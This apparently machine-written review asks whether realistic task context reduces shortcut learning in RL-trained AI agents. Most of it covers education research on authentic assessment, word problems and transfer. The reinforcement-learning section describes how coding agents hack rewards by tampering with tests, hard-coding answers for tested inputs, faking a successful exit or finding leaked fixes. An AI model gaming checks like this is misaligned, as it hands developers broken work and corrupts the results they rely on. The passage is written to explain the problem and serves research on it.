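# Does authentic task context reduce shortcut learning in reinforcement-trained agents?

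## What authentic assessment, shortcuts and reward hacking are

Authentic assessment means judging what students can do by giving them tasks that resemble situations where people use the skill outside school. For example, a nursing student might look after a simulated patient, and a history student might work from original documents. The usual contrast is with a decontextualized test, which leaves out the setting, purpose and materials of real use. Advocates have argued since the late 1980s that realistic tasks measure understanding more accurately than decontextualized tests. Many educators also expect performance on realistic tasks to carry over better to new problems, and expect the tasks to be harder to game.

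AI agents are systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. Developers train many of these agents by rewarding high scores, and the agents sometimes find ways to score well without doing the work. A parallel hope is that agents would learn the job instead if their training tasks looked more like real jobs.

A shortcut is a way to get a good score that does not need the intended skill or that breaks the task's requirements. For example, a pupil might skip the story in a word problem, pick out the two numbers and divide one by the other. This earns full marks on a division worksheet but gives a fractional answer when the problem is how many buses a group needs. Similarly, a coding agent that is asked to fix a bug and scored by automatic tests might write code that returns the expected answers for exactly the test inputs, without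 fixing the bug. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes hard-coded solutions of this kind among its examples of how language models exploit an imperfect score. The question is whether more task context (the setting, purpose, materials, people, rules and consequences around the bare problem) makes such shortcuts rarer.

### What makes an assessment authentic

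Much of the vocabulary comes from Grant Wiggins, an American researcher and consultant on school reform. *The Case for Authentic Assessment* (Wiggins, 1990) called an assessment authentic when it directly examines "student performance on worthy intellectual tasks", such as conducting research, revising a piece of writing until it works, or arguing a case in a debate. Conventional tests use proxy items, simpler substitutes from which testers infer how a student would do on the actual task. Wiggins compared this to inferring driving ability from a written test alone. He wanted students to justify their answers, since a conventional test credits a correct response whatever the reasons behind it. He also wanted them to know the challenge in advance, as a musician knows about a recital. He thought multiple-choice tests were probably adequate for merely monitoring performance and did not propose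 abolishing them.

Realism is a smaller part of this than the word "authentic" suggests. Wiggins, in *What is “authentic assessment”?*, an essay from almost 25 years after his first article on the subject, points back to his original wording, "representative challenges within a given discipline", and insists that the challenge need be neither hands-on nor set in the everyday world. His favourite example is pure mathematics. Students know that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right triangle add up to the square on the longest side; they have to find out whether other figures would do as well. (They would, provided the three figures have the same shape.)

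*A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment* (Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, 2004) tied the idea more closely to professional work. It defines an authentic assessment as one that requires the same combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that students will need in the "criterion situation", a real situation from professional life or a simplified version that a beginner can manage. An assessment can resemble that situation along five dimensions.

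| Dimension | What should match the real situation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The activity, its complexity, and how much say the worker has in it | A simple real problem calls for a simple test task |
| Physical context | Place, tools, information and time | A soldier who can find the fault in a jeep in a clean garage may fail in a war zone |
| Social context | Whether people work alone or together | Teamwork is authentic only if the job involves a team |
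| Result or form | A product or performance from real life, with several pieces of evidence | Students defend their work before others, to show that their mastery is genuine |
| Criteria | The standards that apply in real work, announced beforehand | Employees usually know how their employers will judge them |

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and an assessment can be high on one and low on another. Fidelity, which is how closely a simulated task matches the real one, also varies by degree, and it can be high in appearance but low in the thinking the task demands. For example, a test could reproduce the war zone in every detail and still require test-takers only to name an engine part.

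Gulikers and colleagues also asked 28 students and 11 teachers at a nursing college which dimensions mattered most. Task came first overall, then result and criteria, with physical and social context far behind. The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the anonymous answers ruled out statistical tests. Also, when the same people compared whole descriptions of assessments, most groups still rated one with an unrealistic task as fairly authentic. The ranking is still a useful caution for anyone building a realistic environment for an AI agent, because lifelike files and tools supply physical context but don't by themselves make the criteria authentic.

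The wider literature defines authentic assessment even more loosely. Frey, Schmitt and Allen's *Defining Authentic Classroom Assessment* (2012) reviewed 109 publications that defined the term and found nine components, including complex tasks, collaboration, known scoring criteria and several indicators. Realism appeared in only 60% of the definitions for school-aged children and 48% of those for college and job training. So a study that reports an effect of "authentic" tasks may have changed the setting, the scoring or the amount of feedback, and readers can tell which only from the details of its design.

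### Authenticity as a promise of validity

Whether a realistic task makes a score more trustworthy is a question about validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgment of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score. On this view, a claim such as "a high mark means the pupil can reason with division" can be valid, but the test itself cannot. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct, and Messick named two ways a score can fail to reflect it.

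Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out important parts of the ability, as a driving test on paper does. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when factors unrelated to the ability raise or lower scores. For example, heavy reading demands in a science test lower the marks of poor readers who know the science. Messick called the reverse construct-irrelevant easiness. Extraneous clues in a question may let some people answer correctly without the skill, or a sight-reading exercise may use a piece that a performer has already practised. This is close to a shortcut, though the performer may not be trying to get round anything.

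Messick did not think the label "authentic" settled either problem. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) described authenticity and directness as "promissory validity claims". Authenticity is the claim that the assessment leaves out nothing important, and directness is the claim that it lets in nothing irrelevant. Both need evidence, like any other claim about what a score means. In a later version of the argument, Messick called it misguided to praise performance tests merely for avoiding abstract problems and separate component skills, which have a legitimate place in teaching. What mattered was complete coverage of the construct, which a realistic setting may or may not provide.

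### How reinforcement learning rewards a shortcut

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the attempt with a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

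In one of the simplest versions the adjustment to the weights θ is

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the task, y is the attempt, and π(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to that attempt. The reward is r, b is the typical reward it is compared with, and η is a small step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more probable. The update makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if its reward is below b. The grader affects the update only through r, so an honest repair and a trick that earn the same reward get the same credit.

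That is the root of reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward through a fault in the scoring without doing the task as intended. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how the problem arises in the environments (the tasks, files, tools and rules) used to train coding agents. The builder of an environment takes a past bug and its fix from a public software project, sets the code back to its state before the fix, and gives the agent the bug report. The agent earns reward by passing hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing them approximates a correct fix, but an agent may also pass by tampering with the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, or making the program exit early with a signal of success. In some environments it can find the published fix, a leak that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls a recurring failure in this kind of training.

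Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between the grader's reward and what the developers want as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r* is what the developers want and r̃ is the reward the grader gives. They attribute the gap to compression. A grader reduces the many aspects of what people want from a piece of work to one number, so very different attempts, such as a sound proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. A formal definition from 2022, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, calls a reward hackable if there are two ways of behaving where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true objective. This is a weak condition because it requires only that such a pair exist, not that training ever find it.

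### Misleading cues and scoring flaws

Some shortcuts arise even when the grader works correctly. If the sink stands under a window in every house where the robot trains, the robot could learn to carry mugs to the window. Every reward would be correct, since each mug did end up in the sink, and the mistake would appear only in a house where the sink is somewhere else. The window is a misleading cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the resulting failure goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues an unintended objective "despite correct training feedback".

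In another example from Dharna and colleagues, the robot earns reward for reducing visible clutter, so it may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Here the score is already wrong during training because of a scoring flaw, a gap between what the grader rewards and what the designer wants.

Writers do not always distinguish these two problems; Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. But the remedies differ. Training in houses with sinks in different places would break the link between the sink and the window, but it would not stop a robot from hiding clutter, which works in any house. A better measure of tidiness would discourage hiding clutter but leave the link with the window intact. The pupil who divides without reading has learned a misleading cue from worksheets on which division was always right,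 while the agent that writes special cases for the tests is exploiting a scoring flaw.

Messick's two threats roughly match this distinction. A misleading cue produces construct-irrelevant easiness, while a scoring flaw often comes from underrepresentation, as when tests cover only a few inputs and leave out the rest of what a correct program must do. In his analysis, authenticity is meant to remedy underrepresentation but not misleading cues.

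### How context might reduce shortcuts, or add to them

The simplest way context might help is by making clear what the task requires. A pupil who has to order the buses has a reason to round up, and an agent that is told why a user needs the repair can work out which solutions would be useless. This helps if the shortcut came from misunderstanding. There is less reason to expect it to help an agent in training, because the update formula has no term for understanding, so an agent that understands the purpose is still rewarded for taking the shortcut.

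Context may also make cues less regular. On a worksheet, every story may contain two numbers and call for the same operation. Real materials usually mix relevant with irrelevant information, as Gulikers and colleagues note, and a rule such as "divide the larger by the smaller" will then start to give wrong answers. This benefit comes from variation, which a realistic task can lack. If an agent trains a million times in the same lifelike house, the sink is always under the window, and the agent could still learn to rely on that cue.

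A rich setting may also hide the grader. Wang and colleagues argue that training can lead a model to treat the evaluator as a target separate from the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures something similar by scoring models' written reasoning for predictions of what the evaluator will accept. If nothing in the environment shows which part of the work counts, or that anyone is scoring it, such predictions become harder and doing the whole job may be the safest course. This is in tension with the educational tradition, since both Wiggins and Gulikers and colleagues want the criteria known beforehand. The two are partly compatible, because a student can know that an essay will be marked on its argument without seeing the marker's checklist, and an agent can know what counts as a good repair without being able to read the tests.

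Finally, a fuller task gives the grader more to check. Wiggins asked for reasons as well as answers, and the framework of Gulikers and colleagues adds several pieces of work and a defence in front of other people. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that tests can verify whether a code change passes, but not whether the agent produced it through legitimate engineering. An agent in a realistic environment leaves a trail of commands, files and messages that could show how it made the change. This trail reduces shortcuts only if the grader uses it, which costs money. In 1990 Wiggins gave the cost of scoring judgment-based tasks as about $2 per student, compared with 1 cent for multiple choice.

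For all four routes, context might instead make the problem worse. Messick considered irrelevant clues an especially serious concern in "richly contextualized assessments", and quoted Wiggins's remark that "the complexity of context is made manageable by contextual clues". People cope with a complicated situation by picking up hints from it, some of which will have nothing to do with the skill being tested. For an agent, context can also add scoring flaws. An agent that answers a bare question has no test file to delete or log to alter, but one given a working computer, a project history and a user to please might exploit any of them. Whether context helps or harms overall is an empirical question. Four cases from education and five from reinforcement learning test these routes, starting with the pupil and the buses.

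## Word problems: do realistic details stop pupils from answering mechanically?

A word problem sets a calculation in a short story. The article *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* ("How old is the captain?", 1980) describes a test of whether children check that the story contains the information needed to answer its question. A member of the elementary-school team at the IREM de Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching, asked 97 pupils aged about seven to nine, "A boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" Seventy-six pupils worked out an age from the numbers, although the team had taken it for granted that children make this check.

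The team then tried similar absurd problems in 13 classes. Of 171 pupils in the younger classes, 127 gave an answer without voicing any doubt, as did 23 of 118 in the older ones. Not all of them were calculating mechanically. One pupil was asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. Adding gave 130 and subtracting gave 120, which seemed too old, so the pupil divided and got 25. This pupil used knowledge of the world to choose an operation, but did not question whether the shepherd's age could be worked out from the number of animals.

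Mathematics educators call this habit of setting aside what one knows about the world when solving school problems the suspension of sense-making. It also affects problems that do have a sensible answer. The best-known example is a bus problem from the third national assessment of mathematics in the United States, whose results appeared in 1983. The division leaves a remainder, but the answer has to be a whole number of buses. Selter gave 24 fourth-graders a German version with 820 football supporters and buses that seat 40, as described in *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling* (Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2010). Twenty-one children correctly calculated 20.5, but only seven of them answered 21 buses. Eight answered 20, and six answered 20½ or 20 with a remainder. In a larger American study by Silver and colleagues, 43% of pupils in grades six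 to eight gave a sensible answer to a problem of this type.

Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure studied the habit more systematically in 1994, with 75 Flemish fifth-graders and ten pairs of problems. One problem in each pair needed only routine arithmetic, such as adding the 8 km and 15 km of a walking tour. The other looked similar but required some thought about the situation. For example, pupils had to work out how far apart Bruce and Alice live if he lives 17 km from their school and she lives 8 km from it. (The answer could be anything from 9 to 25 km, depending on the directions.) The researchers counted a reaction as realistic if the answer or an added comment took the situation into account. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer report in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World* that only 17% of reactions to the second kind of problem were realistic. The rate was 59% for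 a problem about sharing balloons and 49% for one about buses, but no more than 17% for any of the other eight. Researchers in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Venezuela and elsewhere have found similar results.

### Palm's rewritten problems

One reply to these results is that the problems were themselves unrealistic, since nobody in the story seems to need the answer and the pupil has no part in it. Palm (2007), in *Impact of authenticity on sense making in word problem solving*, tested whether pupils would answer more sensibly if the wording were closer to real life. Palm counted a problem as more authentic if the event could really happen, someone in that situation would ask the question, the purpose was clear and the details were specific. Palm changed only the text so that teachers could use the method in an ordinary lesson.

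The participants were 161 eleven-year-olds in eight classes, which Palm drew at random from the 33 in one Swedish city. Within each class, pupils were randomly assigned either the standard or the authentic wordings. They all solved the same easy warm-up problem and then six target problems during a normal mathematics lesson with their own teacher. A researcher interviewed each pupil individually afterwards.

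| | Standard wording | More authentic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 360 students are going on a school trip by bus | The whole school is going on a trip on 15 May, and the pupil is one of the organisers who will order the buses |
| Information | Each bus holds 48 students | The school's lists show 360 students, and the teacher says that the company's buses hold 48 each |
| Task | State how many buses are required | Fill in the company's order form, with name, school, date, number of buses and any other requirements |

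Both require the same calculation, 360 ÷ 48 = 7.5. Seven buses seat 336 students and leave 24 behind, so the school needs eight. The other problems also had an obvious calculation that gives a wrong or doubtful answer. The next table shows the percentage of solutions that fitted the real situation and the percentage in which the pupil noticed the difficulty, whether or not it affected the written answer.

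| Problem | Obvious answer | What is wrong with it | Sensible solution: standard / authentic | Noticed the difficulty: standard / authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share 18 balloons among 4 children | 4.5 | Half a balloon is useless | 72 / 84 | 94 / 90 |
| Order buses | 7.5 | Half a bus cannot run | 75 / 95 | 84 / 97 |
| Saw 1 m planks from four 2.5 m planks | 10 | Each plank yields two and a leftover, so 8 | 30 / 58 | 32 / 58 |
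| Fit 10-minute rides into 45 minutes a day for 4 days | 18 | Only 4 rides fit in a day, so 16 | 19 / 49 | 21 / 49 |
| Predict a 10,000 m time from a 10-second 100 m | 1,000 seconds | Nobody can sprint that far | 0 / 22 | 24 / 42 |
| Fill a 20 cm bowl that is 2 cm deep after a minute | 10 minutes | The depth does not rise steadily | 2 / 3 | 9 / 11 |
| All six | | | 33 / 51 | 43 / 57 |

The authentic wording raised the share of sensible solutions by 18 percentage points. The differences were statistically significant for every problem except the balloons and the bowl. The study's strongest feature is random assignment, which makes it unlikely that more able pupils happened to get the authentic wording.

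However, the size of the gain depends partly on the interviews. In the plank problem, 14 pupils with the authentic wording answered 10 but told the interviewer they had been thinking of gluing or nailing the leftover pieces together. Only three pupils with the standard wording said this. Palm reasonably treated it as evidence that they had engaged with the situation, but a pupil could also have thought of the glue when the interviewer asked. If only written work is counted, the gap for the plank problem shrinks from 28 points to 8 (24% with the standard wording and 32% with the authentic wording). Across all six problems, the written-work averages are about 31% for the standard wording and 45% for the authentic one, a gap of roughly 13 points.

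Palm also could not tell which of the changes mattered, because the new versions gave a purpose, put the pupil in the story and described the situation more fully, all at once. The new running problem asked how long the pupil thinks the run will take instead of what the time will be, and informal conversations suggested that this helped. It also supplied a distance runner's time for comparison, though only five pupils used it.

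Results on the bowl problem hardly changed, because pupils treated the picture as decoration and looked for what they needed in the text. In a follow-up, Palm used a figure made of a wide cylinder with a narrower one on top. Far more pupils took the shape into account when the figure included measurements. They could reason about the shape once they saw from the measurements that it was part of the problem.

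A later attempt to reproduce the main result failed. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *When a half and a half are not a whole*, gave 33 Canadian sixth-graders standard wordings and 32 enriched ones. The rates of realistic responses were 26% and 28%. The pupils had read the stories, since they first answered multiple-choice questions about them and got about 86% right. But the study differed from Palm's in several ways. Only two of the six enriched texts came from Palm, the bus order was not among them, and the extra questions may have distracted pupils from the story. Fitzpatrick also mixed the realistic problems with routine ones, whereas all of Palm's target problems required realistic thinking. If a few routine problems are enough to make pupils answer mechanically again, better wording would do little on a normal worksheet, where most problems are routine.

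### What pupils thought the problem was asking

The interviews in Palm's study point to two main reasons for the mechanical answers. Many pupils picked out the numbers and calculated without thinking about the situation. "I did not think about buses, it was just 7.5," one of them said. Others noticed the difficulty but ignored it because of their beliefs about school mathematics. A pupil who answered 1,000 seconds to the running problem explained that "they want to know if I can calculate 10×100". Lack of knowledge was a minor cause, affecting only a few pupils on the running problem.

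The running problem shows how strong these beliefs were. With the standard wording, 20 pupils noticed that a runner gets tired, but none let this affect their written answer. With the authentic wording, 33 noticed, and 17 let it affect their answer. But eight of those 17 left the answer blank, because they did not want to write something false and still did not think they were allowed to estimate. Palm counted these blanks as sensible.

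De Corte and colleagues describe such beliefs as the rules of a game in which every problem has a solution, the solution is a single number, and pupils find it by combining the numbers in the text, probably all of them. They note that there is little direct evidence for this exact list. Still, the rules fit what pupils say and work well on most textbook exercises, and good pupils may know them best. Fitzpatrick describes a study by Wyndhamn and Säljö in which groups of 10- to 12-year-olds discussed a problem much like the one about Bruce and Alice. Most groups answered that it depends, but the group of high achievers insisted on a single number, although its members had recognised in discussion that there could be several.

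Besides the misleading cue from worksheets, there is evidence that marking can reward mechanical answers. Verschaffel and two colleagues asked 332 student teachers to mark pupils' answers to problems where simple arithmetic gives an unrealistic result. The student teachers marked unrealistic answers as correct in 56% of cases and realistic ones in only 47%. A pupil taught by them could lose marks by thinking about the bus. A richer story would then encourage answers that the teacher might mark wrong, and a pupil who answered 7.5 to the bus problem would be responding rationally to the teacher.

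### Hints and warnings

In most experiments, telling pupils not to ignore reality barely helped, though it should have if they ignore it because they think they are supposed to. At the top of the test, Yoshida and colleagues warned one group of Japanese fifth-graders that some problems were difficult or impossible because the text was unclear, and invited them to explain why. Realistic reactions rose from 15% to 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. Dewolf and colleagues repeated a warning on every page for Belgian and Turkish pupils, with no better result. They also tried pictures of the situation, but a later study found that pupils barely looked at them.

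More specific prompts had slightly more effect. Xin and colleagues told one group of Chinese pupils that some problems were harder than they seemed, and asked another to consider what real situation lay behind each problem and whether straightforward arithmetic was appropriate. The rates of realistic reactions were 21% and 28%, respectively. In a Swiss study with seventh-graders, Reusser and Stebler found that general warnings had no effect, but a sentence inside a particular problem, such as an instruction to study the picture carefully, increased the number of realistic reactions. When the prompt is inside the problem, pupils don't have to work out which problems it applies to.

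Showing pupils what a realistic answer looks like can even make them less likely to give one. In another of Fitzpatrick's experiments, pupils who saw a worked example of a realistic problem on the front page gave realistic responses 19% of the time, compared with 27% for pupils who did not. The difference remained after adjusting for scores on a reasoning test. However, the experiment assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils to the two conditions, so other differences between the schools might explain it.

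Individual help was more effective. De Corte, Verschaffel and Lasure interviewed the 15 most realistic and the 15 least realistic pupils from a written test, who had given 39% and 8% realistic reactions respectively. An interviewer showed them a classmate's realistic answer, asked whether that answer or their own was better, and then offered stronger help, such as drawing a diagram. The overall rate of realistic reactions rose to 57%. This confirms that many children had the knowledge they needed, but they needed a good deal of prompting to use it. Whole courses built around realistic problems have also changed pupils' habits, but these courses change the teaching rather than the test.

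### When realism misleads

The British researchers Cooper and Dunne objected to the assumption, made so far in this section, that a more realistic answer is a better one. A pupil who takes a story seriously has to guess which parts of reality the test-writer wants considered. In the bus problem, the pupil should notice that the number of buses must be whole, but should not suggest that a few students will be ill that day or that three can squeeze onto two seats. Cooper and Dunne found that some pupils raised general considerations like these when the marking scheme wanted one specific consideration, and did not always get full credit. The main reason was that they interpreted the task's demands differently, and how likely pupils were to do this depended on their social class. According to Verschaffel and colleagues, working-class children were more likely to stay within an everyday frame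 of reference and to give answers that conventional marking treats as less appropriate.

Cooper and Harries (2005), in *Making sense of realistic word problems*, found a similar pattern among 10- and 11-year-olds with a problem about a lift carrying people during the morning rush. Like the bus problem, it involves division with a remainder, and working-class children were especially likely to miss the conventional answer. A child who reasonably points out that the lift will not be full on every trip, or that some people will take the stairs, loses the mark.

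In Messick's terms this is construct-irrelevant variance, because the score depends partly on familiarity with an unwritten convention. Researchers may also misjudge which answers are mechanical. In Selter's study a boy called Boris wrote "20 1/2 buses", which looks like a typical unthinking answer. When the interviewer asked what he meant, he described 20 full buses and one with half its seats taken, and concluded that the answer was 21. A few of Palm's pupils explained 7.5 buses in the same way. More context gives pupils more to interpret, so a marker who sees only the final number may misjudge more pupils.

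Pupils and test-writers may not agree on which problems are realistic. Schlüter, Besser and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived authenticity in solving mathematical reality-based test items*, asked 258 German eighth-graders about problems from a national test. Neither the pupils' own characteristics nor whether a problem's details matched the outside world explained much of how authentic the pupils found it. Pupils found problems more interesting and enjoyable when they felt authentic. The study did not examine whether these problems also produced more sensible answers, but it suggests that designers cannot count on pupils noticing the realism.

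### Ordering the buses by telephone

Some researchers changed the situation itself as well as the text. In interviews, DeFranco and Curcio first asked 20 American sixth-graders how many 40-seat buses were needed to carry 328 senior citizens. The division gives 8.2, so the answer is nine buses. Two children gave an appropriate answer, and 17 of the other 18 misinterpreted the remainder. A month later, the same children received a fact sheet about taking 32 children to a party at a restaurant in five-seat minivans. They had to work out how many minivans were needed and order them by telephone. The researcher, who had left the room supposedly to see another student, answered the call.

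This time 16 of the 20 responded sensibly. Thirteen ordered seven minivans (32 ÷ 5 = 6.4). Three ordered six and explained that a car or other small vehicle could take the remaining two children, an answer that would have been wrong under a strict marking key.

The rise from 10% to 80% is far larger than anything that wording or warnings achieved, but the evidence for what caused it is weaker than in Palm's study. There were only 20 children, all did the two tasks in the same order, and there was no comparison group. The second task also had easier numbers, and its fact sheet stated that the law prohibited more than five children in a minivan, which rules out squeezing in the last two. As Fitzpatrick points out, no group received the fact sheet without having to make the call, so the study cannot separate the effects of the telephone and the richer text.

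Other studies support this conclusion. Reusser and Stebler gave pupils actual planks, a saw and a metre stick, and Säljö and Wyndhamn moved a task from the mathematics lesson to a social science class. Verschaffel and colleagues conclude that changes to the setting improve results much more than general warnings do. By comparison, changing only the wording added 18 points in Palm's sample, or about 13 on the written work, and almost nothing in Fitzpatrick's. Rewording therefore probably produces a modest gain, which may disappear when the realistic problems appear among routine ones.

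A real order differs from a realistic story because the answer has to work. A pupil who writes 6.4 minivans on a worksheet may get credit for the division, but a pupil who is actually ordering minivans has to ask for a whole number. Similarly, a pupil who saws real wood can see that a half-metre piece is left over. Palm's order form imposed a similar requirement on paper by asking for a number of buses that a company could supply, and the bus problem had the highest success rate of the six. Part of the apparent benefit of context may therefore come from a change in which answers are acceptable. The social science lesson had no such practical check on the answer, but it did take pupils out of the mathematics lessons where they had learned that 7.5 buses was an acceptable answer.

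## Teaching through realistic tasks: what transfers to new problems

Rewriting a bus problem, or having a child order minivans by telephone, changes how pupils do on one task. Teachers who build whole lessons around realistic work hope for a more lasting benefit called transfer, where pupils apply what they learned on one kind of task to another. After weeks of calculating a vending machine's profits, a class should do better on problems about car insurance, and perhaps on a page of plain decimals. Testing for transfer also exposes shortcuts, because a trick that fits only the practice problems fails when the problems change.

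### Four weeks of projects against a textbook

One direct test of this hope found no benefit. Webb and Yasui (1992), in *The Influence of Problem Context on Mathematics Performance*, followed three seventh-grade classes taught by the same teacher at an American city school. They randomly assigned two classes to realistic projects and one to the textbook. All three classes first spent six weeks on arithmetic with whole numbers and decimals. For the next four weeks, the project classes worked on tasks that took a week or two each, such as finding out how the school vending machine's profit depended on which store supplied it, or what it costs to own a car. The textbook class solved problems such as finding the cost of ten oranges at $0.44 each. Pupils in all three classes worked in small groups and had the same training in helping one another, so the main difference was the problems.

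Everyone then took the same test, and 82 pupils had complete results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the questions of each type.

| Type of problem | Example | Textbook class (32 pupils) | Project classes (50 pupils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical exercise | 3 × 3.5 + 2 × 1.50 | 43 | 46 |
| Short word problem | The cost of 2 notebooks at $3.50 and 3 pens at $1.50 | 60 | 57 |
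| Extended word problem, in several steps | A vending machine's monthly takings before and after a price rise | 53 | 46 |

The differences followed no consistent pattern, and none was statistically significant. The project pupils did no better even on questions about the vending machine, which they had studied in class. Two of these questions asked how much money a candy bar would bring in over a month. Of the project pupils, 44% answered the first correctly and 42% the second, compared with 66% of the textbook class on both. Misplaced decimal points explain much of that gap.

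Context helped pupils on problems that included it. While 39% of all pupils got the numerical exercise in the table right, 68% solved the notebook problem, which Webb and Yasui had designed to need the same operations. Pupils also misplaced decimal points less often, with 39% doing so in the numerical exercise and 1% in the notebook problem. They know roughly what pens cost, so a total that is far off looks wrong to them. But they can make this check only when the problem is about money, and four weeks of projects about money did not make them reliably better at decimals without context.

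The study is too small to rule out a benefit. It had only one textbook class, which was slightly ahead at the start. Four weeks is also a short time to change how pupils approach problems. Webb and Yasui suggested that the test may also have been too structured. It split each extended problem into steps and provided a blank for each answer, partly because the teachers feared the problems would otherwise be too hard. If the projects had taught pupils to plan a long calculation, they would have had little chance to show it on this test.

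### Courses that produced gains

Researchers who changed more of the teaching have reported better results. *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School* (Verschaffel and De Corte, 1997) describes an experiment with one class of 10- and 11-year-olds and two control classes. The experimental class treated word problems as modelling exercises. Pupils discussed what a proposed solution assumed about the situation and whether those assumptions were appropriate. They became more inclined to reason realistically than the control pupils, and the effect extended to transfer problems. Because there was only one experimental class, the result shows that such a change is possible but is weak evidence of how large it would usually be.

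The Jasper series, a set of video problems from a research group at Vanderbilt University, also required more of pupils than ordinary word problems do. Small groups explored a realistic situation, searched for the extra information they needed and discussed their options before working out a solution (Pongsakdi, Laine and colleagues, 2016, *Improving word problem performance in elementary school students by enriching word problems*). The Vanderbilt group reported in 1992 that the series improved problem solving and planning. A typical textbook problem needs little of either, since it has a simple goal and supplies only the numbers required. One analysis of Greek fifth-grade textbooks found that pupils could solve around 90% of the word problems by turning the text directly into a calculation.

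Pongsakdi and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary teachers could produce similar gains without researchers running the lessons. Five Finnish teachers attended three afternoon seminars on writing better word problems, then taught as they saw fit. Their 98 pupils took a short test before and after, as did 72 pupils of five other teachers. In one problem, Liisa ate two chocolates a day and emptied the bowl in two weeks, and pupils had to work out how many it had held. A pupil who just adds or multiplies the two numbers gets 4, but the answer is 28. In another, Paula buys food for her birthday party and three friends come, so four people share the cost.

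On three problems like the one about chocolates, the average score rose from 1.72 to 2.02 out of 3 in the experimental group and fell from 1.49 to 1.29 in the other group. Pongsakdi and colleagues describe this as a moderate effect (partial η² = 0.07, meaning the difference between the groups' changes accounted for about 7% of the variation left after other factors). The effect on the party problem was small (0.02). The evidence is only suggestive, because the experimental teachers had volunteered for the seminars and because part of the difference came from the other group's decline, which was not statistically significant. The seminar leaders also interpreted realism loosely, allowing any situation that pupils could conceive of, including ones from fairy tales.

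The largest trial tested Knowledge in Action, a programme that replaces much of the lecturing in Advanced Placement (AP) courses with projects. In AP courses, American high-school students study college-level material and sit a national exam, on which a score of 3 or more out of 5 can earn college credit. Edutopia's *New Research Makes a Powerful Case for PBL* (2021) describes government students arguing historic Supreme Court cases in a mock court, and environmental science students visiting a strawberry farm and designing solutions to problems such as water shortages.

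*The Impact of Project-Based Learning on AP Exam Performance* (Saavedra, Lock Morgan and colleagues, 2022) compared the programme with lecture-based courses in five large, mostly urban school districts. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, an American register of randomized trials, the researchers randomly assigned 74 schools, and 37 project schools and 31 comparison schools remained at the end, with 3,645 observations. Nearly half of the project students passed the AP exam, 8 percentage points more than in the comparison schools. When the same teachers taught the course for a second year, the gap was 10 points. Students from both poorer and richer households gained.

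This is stronger evidence than the school mathematics studies provide. Everyone took the same conventional exam, so teachers could not have produced the gain by marking projects generously, and students had to apply what they learned from the projects in a very different format. However, schools in one group were more likely to drop out than schools in the other, which can bias a comparison, although only six schools left. *Can Project-Based Learning Work in AP Courses?* (2022), a summary for teachers, adds that the project teachers had chosen to take part and that their schools already favoured the approach. Lucas Education Research, which belongs to the same foundation as Edutopia, paid for the trial.

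### Realism or better teaching?

All of the successful courses changed more than the realism of the tasks. The Knowledge in Action teachers received a complete curriculum, a four-day summer institute, four more full days of training and coaching on demand. They also spent less time on test preparation and more on debates and simulations. Saavedra and several colleagues wrote in Phi Delta Kappan in 2021 that the training and coaching likely mattered as much as the curriculum and materials. The trial is therefore evidence for the package as a whole, and a lecture course with equally good coaching might have produced some of the same gain.

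The modelling course changed both the problems and the standard for a good answer. When a class discusses the assumptions behind every solution, a student will probably point out that 7.5 buses is not a realistic answer. Pongsakdi and colleagues argue that changing the standard is essential, and that adding realistic problems achieves little unless teachers' beliefs about word problems change too. This fits the finding that student teachers often marked unrealistic answers as correct.

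Webb and Yasui came closest to changing only the problems, keeping the teacher, the group work and the mathematical content the same, and they found no effect. One small study is not conclusive, but it suggests that the gains in other studies are more likely to have come from changes in teaching and marking than from the problems.

### Measuring cups against meaningless symbols

Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler argued in 2008 that concrete examples can hinder transfer. They taught undergraduates a mathematical system with three elements that combine like the hours on a clock numbered 0, 1 and 2, so 1 + 2 gives 0 and 2 + 2 gives 1.

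Some students learned the system from pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full, and worked out what was left over after combining cups. Two cups that are each two-thirds full hold four-thirds of a cup, which fills one cup and leaves a third. Other students learned the same rules through arbitrary combinations of shapes, such as a circle and a flag. Both groups then answered questions about a children's game with three objects. The researchers told them that the game's rules were like those they had just learned and showed them some examples.

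Trninic, Kapur and Sinha report in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* that the two groups in the main experiment learned the original system about equally well. The 18 students who saw shapes got 80% correct, and the 20 who saw cups got 76%. On the game, the shapes group scored 76% and the cups group scored 44%.

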